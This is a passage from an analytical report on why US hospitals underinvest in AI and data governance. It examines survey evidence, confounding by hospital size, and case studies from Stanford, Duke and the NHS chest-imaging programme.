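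"Lack of resources" is also an easy answer. It can mean that a hospital cannot afford governance or that it would rather buy something else. A hospital that has just bought a note-drafting tool had money for AI. Even among the 18% of finance leaders with mature programmes, mostly at large systems, only half said they had enough resources to implement AI, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### Independent hospitals and hospital groups

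The difference between independent hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems offers a better test than leaders' opinions. These 2024 figures from ONC show the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had evaluated most or all of their models:

| Type of hospital | Evaluated for accuracy | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 76% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
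| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 81% |

On accuracy, independent and system hospitals differ by 35 points, while small and large hospitals differ by only nine, which suggests that belonging to a system matters more than a hospital's own size. A 60-bed hospital in a large group can use the head office's analysts, but an independent one of the same size has to find its own. The high figures among for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, also suggest that central organisation helps.

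Independent hospitals fell further behind hospitals in systems between 2023 and 2024. The share that checked the accuracy of most or all of their models went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals and from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems. Both groups had access to the same published frameworks and were subject to the same federal laws, so neither the frameworks nor the laws can easily explain why the gap widened.

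The figures in this comparison are unadjusted, and system hospitals also tend to differ from others in income and software. The survey also asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because head office had tested the model on patients in another city. Some of the gap may therefore reflect group-level testing that provides little information about the individual hospital.

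Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 data found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals in systems and hospitals that built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The researchers suggested that other hospitals might skip it because it costs too much, they lack the skills or a financial incentive, they underestimate the possible harm, or they believe nobody requires it. These explanations are plausible, but the hospitals did not report them as reasons.

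### Costs in one department, benefits in another

A hospital that can afford governance may still fail to fund it, because the department that does the work may get little of the benefit. Suppose a biochemist serves as the laboratory's data steward, which takes $60,000 of staff time a year. The resulting consistent data save the laboratory, the sepsis team, infection control, the quality office and billing $20,000 each. The hospital as a whole saves $100,000, but the laboratory spends $60,000 to save $20,000. A laboratory manager with a tight budget will reasonably assign the biochemist to other work.

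If this happens often, governance should be more common where a central budget pays for it, and departments should argue about data. The system hospitals' lead fits the first prediction. In the 2017 survey, 71% of respondents had seen measures differ between departments, such as clinical and financial ones, and 37% named conflict between departments as a challenge. Neither figure shows that the conflict was about who should pay. No published survey seems to have compared what departments spend on governance with what they gain from it, so the main reason to accept this explanation is that the incentives are clear.

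### Unclear ownership

In the Black Book survey, 33% of leaders said unclear ownership between IT, quality and safety, and compliance slowed their progress on governance. The delay probably arises because each department assumes another is handling the vendor's training terms, or waits for the others to agree.

When ONC asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 38% named four or five parties and only 23% named one. ONC's analysts compare this shared responsibility to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. That works if each group has a different job, but the survey does not show whether the hospitals had divided the work this way.

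Executives also disagree about who should lead. *What Is The C-Suite Getting Wrong About AI Strategy?* (Wicklund, 2025) describes a survey of 300 US healthcare executives by the consultancy Accenture. Among chief executives, 28% thought they should be responsible for redefining the jobs that AI changes, but only 5% of senior executives agreed. About 80% preferred a chief digital officer, and fewer than 4% saw any part for the chief nurse or chief medical officer. The question was about jobs, not data, but the answers suggest that clinical leaders may be left out of data governance, where a steward needs clinical authority to settle a definition such as that of sepsis.

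Naming the people who decide is one of governance's basic tasks, so unclear ownership is partly an example of missing governance rather than a cause of it. A chief executive could name them in a morning, but this may not happen because whoever accepts the role also takes on the burden, which is the same problem the laboratory manager faces.

### Adoption faster than review

Even well-run committees can fall behind. Suppose departments propose 36 tools a year and the committee can review 24. After one year, 12 tools are waiting and a new proposal takes six months to reach the agenda. After two years, the wait is a year, and departments have a strong reason to bypass the committee.

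Many executives believe AI is outpacing governance, and some health IT leaders named this when Becker's asked them about the most dangerous trend in their field (Dyrda, 2026, *The most dangerous trends in health IT*). Richwine and colleagues note that generative AI has spread through US hospitals faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government was paying hospitals large incentives to adopt them. The number of tools could soon grow even faster. In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets any member of a health system's staff set up an AI agent without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*.

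Fast adoption cannot be the original cause, though, because most of the technology leaders surveyed in 2017 lacked complete data governance, years before generative AI reached hospitals. As adoption rose between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy also rose, from 63% to 71%. Fast adoption probably makes an existing shortage of reviewers more harmful, particularly for generative tools, which those figures do not cover.

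### Whether governance slows adoption

The best evidence on the relation between checking AI and adopting it comes from Everson and colleagues, who analysed 2,174 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. They divided hospitals into those already using generative AI built into the EHR, those planning to within a year, and the rest. They also counted how many of three checks each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models: accuracy, bias, and monitoring after launch. Among hospitals that used predictive models, the results were:

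| Checks on predictive AI | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Everson and colleagues summarise this by saying that hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be planning generative AI than already using it. In the raw figures the two shares are equal, but hospitals with less thorough evaluation were more likely to have started. Among hospitals using or planning generative AI, 78% of those with one check were already using it, compared with half of those with all three.

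Other features of the hospitals explain some of that difference. For-profit hospitals evaluated their models unusually often, but only 6.5% already used generative AI and 51.4% planned to. After adjusting for ownership, size, EHR vendor and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started using generative AI than those with one (plausible range 4.5 to 19.6 points).

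Governance may cause the delay, because a hospital that tests every model for accuracy and bias may insist on doing the same for a note-drafting tool, which takes months. Or cautious managers may both test more and buy later, in which case abolishing the tests would not speed them up. Everson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that the hospitals planning to adopt within a year were a mixture of some with little experience of evaluation and some that had evaluated models carefully in the past and wanted stronger evidence first.

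A survey taken at one time cannot show whether governance delays adoption or whether some hospitals are slow by temperament. Following the same hospitals for several years would help, because a hospital should slow down after it introduces new checks if governance causes the delay, but should already have been slow if temperament does. Richwine and colleagues' 2025 study does not settle the question because it measured adoption but not its relation to evaluation.

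The figures are evidence against the idea that governance stops adoption. About 80% of hospitals with all three checks were using generative AI or planning to within a year, compared with 79% of those with one check and 48% of those with none. After adjustment, hospitals with one check were 23.3 points more likely than those with none to be using it or planning to within a year. Some ability to evaluate AI therefore goes with faster adoption, probably because both need analysts and usable data. The most thorough hospitals seem to start somewhat later, and both caution and review time probably contribute.

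### Reliance on the EHR vendor

When an AI tool comes with the record system, a hospital may assume that the vendor has tested it and may lack the information to check. If so, hospitals that depend on a dominant vendor are likely to evaluate these tools less than other hospitals do.

According to ONC, 80% of AI-using hospitals on the market-leading EHR had checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy in 2024, against 52% of those on other systems. Hospitals on the leading system are more often large or part of a group, which may account for much of the difference. Its vendor, Epic, may also make testing easier. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite open-source software from Epic among the tools that let hospitals evaluate models on their own data.

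Vendors have a clearer influence on what hospitals adopt. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals using Epic had generative AI in the EHR, compared with 15.6% of those using Oracle and 14.3% of those using Meditech. Hospitals that used predictive models from their EHR vendor were also 22.4 percentage points more likely to have started using generative AI, rather than only planning to, than hospitals whose models all came from elsewhere. Everson and colleagues conclude that adoption may depend more on the vendor and on money than on a hospital's ability to evaluate what it adopts.

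A hospital willing to audit its AI tools may still lack the documents it needs. In the Black Book survey, 41% of leaders said their main barrier to an audit was limited material from vendors, such as model descriptions and drift reports. Reliance on vendors therefore seems to better explain why hospitals acquire tools before they are ready to govern them than why some hospitals never test anything.

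### Legal pressure

Hospitals have many competing duties and may postpone those that inspectors don't check. If hospitals build governance because the law requires it, the legally required parts should be much more common than the rest.

CHIME's 2023 results are the strongest sign that legal duties change what hospitals do. Governance of access, privacy and security, where HIPAA imposes duties, was more than twice as common as governance of data across all systems of record, which no comparable rule requires. Hospitals have had two decades to get used to HIPAA, however, which may explain part of the difference. Privacy rules are also easier to centralise than data definitions.

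There are many official documents on health AI, but few set concrete expectations that organisations are likely to act on. *Mapping AI regulation in health care with the Health & AI Policy Index* (Moss, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 240 laws, rules, guidelines and standards, mostly from recent years, and rated only 22 of them (9%) as high impact by that measure. Four of those 22 dealt mainly with how organisations govern AI internally. The ratings are rough, since two outside reviewers who re-rated a sample agreed with the editor only 58% and 63% of the time, but even a generous correction would leave most of the catalogue advisory.

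Uncertainty about federal requirements also discourages hospitals from building governance. A hospital that built its purchasing process around the federal source attributes is about to lose them. After a few such reversals, waiting starts to look sensible because it avoids work that may be wasted.

### Frameworks that are hard to apply

A hospital that wants to act may find that the available advice lacks concrete steps. *Making shiny objects illuminating*, an article on language models in US health systems, observes that bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI cannot enforce their recommendations, which may be too idealistic to be practical. The low scores that Alami and colleagues gave most frameworks for practical guidance support this criticism.

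The progress of hospitals in systems is evidence against abstract guidance being the main obstacle, because they have the same advice as independent hospitals. A large group can pay someone to turn a principle into a form and a procedure. Vague frameworks therefore add to the work of governance, especially for hospitals without such a person. If abstraction were the main obstacle, many hospitals would also start and then stall, but the Black Book survey does not show whether the 48% still drafting policies had stalled or had only recently begun.

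### The ease of calling something critical

Some of the gap may come from the survey questions, since respondents can agree that governance is critical without committing to anything. If so, the gap should narrow sharply when a question involves money.

Accenture's survey seems to show this. According to Wicklund, 83% of the executives were piloting generative AI, but only 10% were investing in the data infrastructure needed to take it beyond a pilot. In the article's summary, however, the 10% are those investing *enough*, so many others may have been investing something. Accenture also sells help with this kind of work.

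A similar comparison in the Black Book figures combines two surveys. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* reports two figures as results of one survey: the 80% of leaders who found vendors' claims hard to verify without formal governance, and the 4.2% budget share. Black Book Research's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI* shows that the 80% comes from a separate survey of about 650 leaders. The two figures therefore don't show that the same people value governance and underfund it. In the survey of 182, 26% planned to raise the budget share by at least two percentage points in 2026, and 18% planned no increase.

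Organisations can easily call governance critical, which can make the gap between what they say and what they do look wider than it is. But this cannot explain why independent hospitals test their models so much less often than hospitals that belong to health systems. The best-supported explanation for that difference is that independent hospitals lack the staff and money that a larger group can pool. Weak legal pressure is probably the main reason even well-resourced hospitals leave the less visible work undone.

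### When a small hospital can rely on others

A small hospital without a full governance framework may have made a reasonable choice. It may see too few sepsis cases in a year to test a sepsis alert well, while the vendor can use data from hundreds of hospitals. Its only analyst may do more for patients by fixing the laboratory feed than by completing a 70-item review form. And if the hospital uses only two AI tools, both supplied with its EHR, a standing committee would have little to do.

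The Center for Care Innovations, which supports clinics for low-income patients, similarly advises that most of these organisations do not need a dedicated AI team. They can form a working group from existing staff in IT, compliance, legal affairs and security, who already know how to buy technology and manage risk, and train them in what is new about AI.

This argument is right about the size of the apparatus, but it has limits. The vendor of a sepsis score cannot know that a hospital's night shift charts oxygen late, and a threshold that suits other hospitals may not suit this one. Relying on one trusted supplier will also seldom cover everything. Among hospitals with generative AI in 2025, 85% used some from third-party developers and 61% used some from their EHR vendor.

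A small hospital could safely leave most of the statistical work to others if it kept a few tasks for itself. It needs a list of its AI tools and the data each one receives, someone who knows what the fields in its own records mean, a decision on which data vendors may reuse, and a named person who can switch a tool off. This work could be part of existing jobs. A hospital that cannot manage it has a good reason to delay adopting an AI tool.

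### Shared services and public support

Hospitals can spend less time evaluating AI tools by sharing the work, but only part of it can be shared. Suppose a hospital has nine tools and each takes 200 hours a year to assess. The total is 1,800 hours, roughly one full-time job. Suppose also that half of this time goes on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those about the vendor's terms and training data. If ten hospitals with the same tools split that half, each one's total falls to 990 hours, because each must still spend 900 hours on its own data and patients.

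Gulamali and colleagues propose a national version of this, in which "hubs" such as universities, experienced hospitals and law firms would support smaller "spokes". A coordinating centre would match hubs with spokes. Each spoke would still need its own clinical, technical and managerial staff, though outsiders could fill some gaps. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could serve as hubs, so they have an interest in the funding they recommend.

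The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration that includes hospitals, technology firms and lawyers, began testing the idea in 2024. Its pilot supports four community health centres in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota and one community hospital in North Carolina. Each chose a tool it wanted to use. Two picked note-drafting tools, two picked products from their EHR vendor and one picked a medical device. The five sites get monthly sessions on good practice and individual advice from experienced organisations. An independent evaluation was under way but had no results when Gulamali and colleagues published in October 2025.

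The main precedent is the Regional Extension Centers, which the US government set up in 2010 to help small and rural practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an electronic records system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that signed up were probably already more interested in adopting one, so the centres' help cannot explain the whole difference. The figures also measure only adoption, and a programme could easily help clinics install AI without helping them check it.

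*Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* describes other examples of shared expertise in medicine, including stroke specialists who advise rural hospitals remotely and networks that help small hospitals use antibiotics well. It distinguishes these from fields where best practice is not yet settled and organisations first have to pool their experience. AI governance is still largely one of those fields, so a hub's advice may be less reliable than a stroke centre's.

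Some clinics already get their technology through a shared organisation. *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025) describes OCHIN, a non-profit that serves more than 300 independent organisations with over 10.5 million patients in total. One of its partners, Signature Health in Ohio, has six clinics and four residential facilities and has adopted AI to reduce documentation work (OCHIN, 2026). An arrangement like this could give small clinics one set of contract terms and one team of reviewers, but any fault the team missed would affect every member. These accounts come from OCHIN and do not report how well its members govern their tools.

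Other efforts mostly provide information. A Minnesota resource hub, described in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, carries out research and collects materials for health organisations across the state. The Coalition for Health AI and the National Association of Community Health Centers are working on standards and training for providers with few resources, according to Healthcare Dive. These should make frameworks easier to apply, but organisations still need analysts to apply them. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build that capacity.

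There is disagreement about whether governments should fund this capacity before they require governance. Gulamali and colleagues argue that if the law required local validation now, poorer hospitals could not comply and would have to do without AI. That seems likely for independent hospitals, since few of them evaluate their models today. But CHIME's figures suggest that voluntary governance tends to go no further than the law already requires, so funding alone may produce more AI tools but few checks on them. A government could combine the two by paying for shared evaluators first and announcing a later date from which every hospital must show local results for its high-risk tools.

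## Whether governance reduces AI project failure

It is unclear whether governance makes AI projects less likely to fail, which makes it harder for hospitals to pay for. Consultants and vendors often say that it does, usually citing a ratio, but most of these ratios come from surveys that cannot separate the effect of governance from the effects of an organisation's size and money. The ratios also rarely distinguish projects that went wrong from projects that organisations sensibly stopped.

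### What counts as a failure

An AI project can fail in at least four ways. The hospital may abandon it, never move it past the pilot stage, run it without getting the expected benefit, or harm patients with it. Governance is unlikely to affect all of these in the same direction. A committee that turns down weak tools increases the number of abandoned projects, but if it judges well, it also reduces the number of disappointing or harmful tools in use.

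Suppose a hospital receives ten proposals for AI tools, each costing $200,000 to install. Four would bring benefits worth $500,000 each and six would bring none, but nobody knows in advance which are which. Without a review process, the hospital installs all ten. If it instead spends $20,000 reviewing each proposal, the reviewers reject five of the six useless tools and, by mistake, one of the four useful ones.

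| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Tools installed | 10 | 4 |
| Useful tools installed | 4 | 3 |
| Proposals never installed | 0% | 60% |
| Installed tools that bring no benefit | 60% | 25% |
| Cost of installation and review | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Benefits | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Net gain | $0 | $0.5 million |

Review raises the hospital's failure rate from zero to 60% if failure means never reaching the wards, but cuts it from 60% to 25% if failure means running without benefit. The hospital gains $500,000 because its reviewers are good at picking useful tools. If they rejected six proposals at random, 1.6 useful tools would get through on average, and the hospital would lose $200,000.

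### Where the failure rates come from

Many commonly quoted failure rates predate the current generation of AI and are not about hospitals. Gahi traces several, including an estimate by the research and advisory firm Gartner, from 2015 to 2017, that 60% to 85% of big data projects fail, meaning that organisations abandon them or do not get the value they expected. Gartner did not disclose its method. Another, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat in 2019, is that 87% of data science projects never reach production. Gahi warns that the rates are not comparable and declines to average them, but treats them as independent evidence for the same conclusion. That gives them too much weight, because they measure different outcomes (a project can reach production and still disappoint) and firms that sell advice on data have similar reasons to publish alarming numbers.

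The best-known figure for AI is also 60% and also from Gartner, so people can easily confuse the two. *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025) predicts that through 2026 organisations will abandon 60% of AI projects that lack "AI-ready data". The press release does not explain how Gartner arrived at this forecast. It applies only to projects without suitable data, but people could easily quote it as a failure rate for AI projects in general.

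The forecast also gives no abandonment rate for projects that have AI-ready data, so a hospital can't tell from it how much such data helps. Better data would make little difference if that rate were 55%, but a lot if it were 10%. Gartner's definition makes the comparison harder because it classes data with "issues" as not ready. A project that runs into trouble with its data would therefore tend to be classed as unready afterwards.

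The same press release reports a July 2024 survey of 1,203 data management leaders, 63% of whom said their organisations either lacked the right data management practices for AI or were unsure whether they had them. The survey recorded leaders' views of their own preparations and did not track the outcomes of their projects.

The nearest equivalent for hospitals is a Black Book Research survey of about 650 US hospital leaders, which found that 70% had at least one AI pilot that never got beyond limited use. Its report *First in a Board-Level Series Guiding Hospitals Toward Safe, Equitable, and ROI-Driven* describes the same 70% as having "at least one failed AI pilot". That wording counts every pilot that stayed small as a failure, including any that a hospital ended because the tool did not work.

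Counting hospitals instead of pilots also makes the problem look bigger, as it did with hidden tools in the Paubox survey. If each hospital ran five pilots and each pilot had an 80% chance of success, about 67% of hospitals would still have at least one that didn't get past the pilot stage. A hospital that tries many tools and stops the poor ones is also more likely to be among the 70% than one that tries a single tool and keeps it whether or not it works well.

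This Week Health's *Black Book* summarises another survey by the firm, in which 84% of US health systems had launched AI pilots, 23% had scaled them across the organisation and 19% of leaders had formal AI oversight. The summary treats the lack of scaling as a sign of a governance gap, but these percentages don't show whether organisations with oversight were more likely to scale their pilots.

### Comparisons between governed and ungoverned organisations

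The more relevant surveys compare organisations that have more governance with those that have less, because a failure rate alone cannot show whether governance helps.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 432 respondents in six countries in late 2024. In organisations with high AI maturity, 45% of leaders said their AI projects stay in operation for at least three years, compared with 20% in organisations with low maturity. Gartner sorted organisations by their answers to seven questions about their use of AI, so the two groups differ in much more than governance. Gartner partly attributes the difference to choosing projects for their business value and feasibility, and to good engineering.

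The age of an organisation's AI programme could explain part of the gap. A project that had run for three years by late 2024 must have started by late 2021. Organisations that began later had no such projects, and they would also tend to score low on a scale whose bottom level is "planning/beginning". A project's lifespan is an imperfect measure of success, since a hospital may keep a poor tool because staff depend on it, as some may have done with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

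In the same survey, data availability and quality were among the top obstacles for 34% of leaders in low-maturity organisations and 29% in high-maturity ones. The small difference suggests that maturity does not solve data problems. Mature organisations may be attempting harder projects that expose more faults in their data, but the survey data are not enough to confirm this.

In a later survey of 353 data and AI leaders, Gartner (2026) found that organisations reporting successful AI initiatives invested up to four times as much, as a share of revenue, in "foundational areas" as those with poor outcomes. These areas include data quality, governance, staff skills and change management. The figure combines them, so it doesn't show whether a hospital would benefit more from hiring a data steward or a trainer. Four times is also the largest difference Gartner found, and the typical difference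 could be much smaller. Organisations whose first projects succeeded may also have invested more afterwards because they had more money and enthusiasm.

Black Book makes the strongest claim about healthcare, reporting that health systems with an AI governance council were more than twice as likely as others to see a positive return within 12 months of a pilot. Programmes with dashboards, clear ownership and structured reporting reached an early return in about 7.5 months, compared with about 13.5 months in less structured settings. Advisory Board repeated the claim about governance councils in December 2025.

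The press release does not give the two percentages behind the doubling. It could be a rise from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%, which a finance director would regard very differently. If the average times to return cover only programmes that achieved a return, they leave out those that never did, which may be most of them.

It is also unclear which respondents the numbers describe. The main release refers to US hospital leaders, while Black Book Research's *2026 Health System AI Governance Resource Guide* gives the same seven and a half months for a survey covering North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific and the Middle East. Its stated margin of error, 3.7 percentage points, would fit about 700 respondents. These may be overlapping accounts of one survey. Black Book Market Research's *Download the Governing Hospitals AI* dates the hospital survey to the first half of 2025 and says the firm stratified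 it by bed size, region and ownership. Stratifying ensures that the sample includes both small and large hospitals, but hospitals with councils may still differ from those without, and the release describes no adjustment for size or wealth.

Some of Black Book's narrower findings, on particular practices, are more interesting. Pilots with four to eight weeks of silent testing were 1.75 times as likely to advance without safety concerns, and those with written criteria for each stage had 28% fewer extensions. It makes sense that a written rule would help a committee end a pilot on time. Pilots with a named owner and a tested off switch were also twice as likely to spread across the system within a year, but the hospital may have tested the switch because it already expected to keep the tool. It has little reason to do so for a tool it expects to drop.

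### The ratios in Tiwari's paper

More precise figures appear in *The Strategic Imperative for Healthcare Organizations to Build Proprietary Foundation Models* (Tiwari, 2025), an academic paper arguing that hospitals should build their own large AI models. The paper is a source of the HIMSS figures of 78% and 23%, and it also reports several ratios linking governance to success. Tiwari did not collect these data but cites other studies for them.

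Tiwari writes that organisations with well-defined data strategies have 47% higher success rates in AI implementation than those with ad hoc approaches. If the ad hoc group succeeded 40% of the time, the other group could have succeeded 59% of the time (47% more than 40%) or 87% (47 percentage points more). Tiwari attributes the result to a longitudinal study at Partners HealthCare and cites a 2022 article by Beam and Kohane. In the reference list, that article has a title about biomedical computing in general and appears in an annual review journal, which would be an unusual place to publish a study that followed organisations over time. A 2023 entry by Beam and Kohane does mention a five-year longitudinal study, so Tiwari may have meant to cite that one.

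Tiwari's paper gives a second ratio, that organisations with adaptive governance were 3.2 times as likely to scale their AI successfully, and cites a 2023 article by Liu and colleagues. Judging by its title, that article is about the approach of one organisation, Kaiser Permanente, whereas a ratio of this kind requires data from many organisations. Tiwari's paper also gives 3.2 as the advantage in patentable innovations for organisations with their own AI systems and as the five-year return on investment at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The repetition may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check the original sources.

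Tiwari describes a review of 27 abandoned healthcare AI projects and then states that projects without strong clinical leadership had failure rates 3.8 times as high as those with it. But if every project in the review was abandoned, the failure rate is 100% with or without clinical leaders. Calculating the ratio would require a comparison with projects that survived, and Tiwari mentions none.

Tiwari, citing Lee and colleagues' analysis of 47 implementations, reports that organisations that built their own systems had 64% fewer privacy incidents than those that bought from outside companies. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that governance reduces incidents, because a hospital can govern a purchased tool well or its own tool badly.

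Some of Tiwari's references are certainly real, including the 2017 article by Greenhalgh and colleagues on why health technologies fail to spread, whose framework researchers have since used to study AI in the NHS. But Tiwari also cites what the text calls the landmark study of racial bias in care allocation with a 2022 date and an unfamiliar title, while the well-known study on that subject is from 2019. The four studies behind the ratios remain unconfirmed. They may well exist, but a hospital should not put the ratios in a business case until someone has read the studies and found the numbers there.

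### How size can imitate an effect

An accurate survey could find that organisations with governance succeed with AI about twice as often as those without it, even if governance has no effect. For example, it might cover 100 large health systems, 80 of which have governance, and 100 small ones, 20 of which do. With or without governance, 60% of the large systems and 20% of the small ones succeed. The large systems do better because they can afford analysts and good software. In total, 52 of the 100 systems with governance succeed, compared with 28 of the 100 without it.

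| | With governance | Succeed | Without governance | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large systems | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Small systems | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

A survey that reported only the bottom row would show success rates of 52% for governed organisations and 28% for the rest, and its publisher could truthfully say that governed organisations were almost twice as likely to succeed. Their odds of success (successes divided by failures) would be 2.8 times as high. The difference arises entirely because most governed systems are large, and it disappears when systems are compared only with others in the same size group.

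A slightly stronger link between size and governance would raise the ratio above two. If 90 of the large systems and 10 of the small ones had governance, the success rate would be 56% with governance and 24% without it, even if governance had no effect.

The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes a "persistent digital divide" in AI uptake between hospitals, and in Black Book's budget survey the larger organisations set aside a larger share for governance. Everson and colleagues adjusted for such differences when they studied adoption. None of this shows that Black Book's ratio is wrong. Governance may help beyond the advantage of size, but nobody can work out how much from the published figures.

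Success can also come before governance. Suppose 100 hospitals start using AI with no governance, and 40 succeed. Of those 40, 30 then set up a council to manage their growing number of AI tools, but only 15 of the other 60 do. A survey the following year would find that 30 of the 45 hospitals with a council had succeeded (67%), compared with 10 of the 55 without one (18%). The councils cannot have caused this difference, because they were set up after the hospitals had succeeded or failed.

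In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues examined 17 internal documents from a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China, which introduced AI for triage before consultations, for cancer case meetings and for monitoring drug levels. They conclude that the hospital developed its capacity to govern through deployment, as practical conflicts forced it to settle who owned what. The hospital suspended one of the three services until it had decided who had the authority to update it. The triage service later handled more than 24,000 patient interactions.

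A survey at the end of those 18 months would have shown a well-governed hospital with successful AI, but not which developed first. The case still supports having some governance in place before a tool goes live. The hospital set up a laboratory with a formal mandate, and the framework that Tian and colleagues draw from the experience requires regulatory approval and clear accountability before launch. They worked from the hospital's own records, partly as participants, and did not compare it with another hospital.

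Bias can also make governance look less useful than it is. A hospital may create a committee because a tool has already harmed someone, or use its committee's expertise to attempt harder projects.

### Projects that reviewers stopped

Records of individual reviews avoid some of these problems because they show what the reviewers decided and why. Stanford Health Care in California published such records for its first six assessments. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that tests whether an AI model is fair, useful and reliable in the setting where staff would use it. The team simulates how many patients would benefit given the number of staff available to act on the results, projects the costs, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems. In later stages, the team plans the installation, a silent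 test and monitoring.

Two of the six proposals had moved on to implementation when the paper appeared:

| Proposed use | Patients affected a year | Could it pay for itself? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding narrowed leg arteries | about 1,400 | Yes | Advanced |
| Improving inpatient notes and billing codes | about 35,000 | Yes | Advanced |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | Not advanced; no reason given |
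| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | Not advanced; full-time nurses cost too much for so few patients |
| Spotting a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | No | Not advanced; too few patients |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | about 2,700 | No | Not advanced; missed cases would cost too much relative to the benefit of those caught |

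Stanford had a 67% failure rate if each of the four projects it held back, out of six, counts as a failure. That measure is crude, and Stanford's leaders would probably call the same record good management, since they avoided spending money on tools that could not support themselves. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that fitting one AI model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000. If all four projects would otherwise have gone ahead, holding them back avoided over $800,000 in costs. The hospital also gave up any benefits the projects would have brought, which nobody measured.

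The reviewers did find problems with data. Developers had trained the cancer model on patients who had come to the emergency department, so it might steer help towards people who already seek care readily. For the sepsis model, the reviewers could not establish what a safety test should consist of. But the explanations for the decisions mostly concern cost and patient numbers. The published record therefore gives more support to the claim that review can prevent poor investments than to the claim that data governance rescues projects.

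The team could finish one assessment a month with two in progress at once, so each would take about two months on average. A project can need up to three assessments, one for each stage. If a third of proposals pass the first stage, as with the original six, and those then go through the other two, twelve assessments a year would cover about seven proposals and launch two or three, short of the team's target of three to five.

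Stanford also shortened the process for a pilot of GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, with reviewers doing only the ethical part of the assessment before it began. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* states that every new AI tool now goes through this type of review before adoption. Callahan and colleagues ran the programme they describe, and their paper does not report how the two approved tools performed.

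Duke's programme has a similar structure. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* explains that a model must pass checkpoints in four phases, including a silent test. To judge the programme's effect, one would want to know how many models its reviewers stopped or corrected, and what was wrong with each.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a newer paper from Duke, comes closer to this. It covers Scout, a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise patient records. Staff can save a task they use often, such as a particular kind of summary. At first, only its creator can run it, and a clinician must check each result. To share it with a group of roughly 6 to 20 users, staff must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Tasks approved for everyone who needs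 them also undergo continuing automated checks.

Only two tasks had completed approval for the whole health system, and the rest were still limited to individuals or small groups. A summary designed for one specialist clinic doesn't need to be used elsewhere, though a survey might count such tasks as stalled pilots. Scout logs each run, so when someone discovers a defect, Duke can find out who may have received a faulty answer. That should limit harm even when the original review missed the fault.

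Such misses are likely because 30 runs is a small test. An error that occurs in one run in 20 would not appear in any of the 30 runs about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Even if all 30 runs are error-free, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. Starting with a few users is therefore sensible, as long as someone keeps checking.

### The cost of delay in the NHS

Review can also delay tools that deserve to go ahead. The most detailed evidence is from England, where the NHS launched a £21 million programme in July 2023 to introduce AI that helps read chest X-rays and CT scans. The programme covered 66 of 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional imaging networks. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166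 documents.

The programme expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and to start using AI the following month. The first sites started in May 2024. The tools were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024, and at 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start. Counting trusts without the tools in use as failures would give a failure rate of 64% in November 2024 and 35% in June 2025.

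Three networks that the researchers followed closely show where the time went:

| | Contract signed | Delay against plan | First use on patients | Time from contract to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | – | December 2023 | 1 month |
| First network | March 2024 | 4 months | September 2024 | 6 months |
| Second network | May 2024 | 6 months | July 2024 | 2 months |
| Third network | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 | 4 months |

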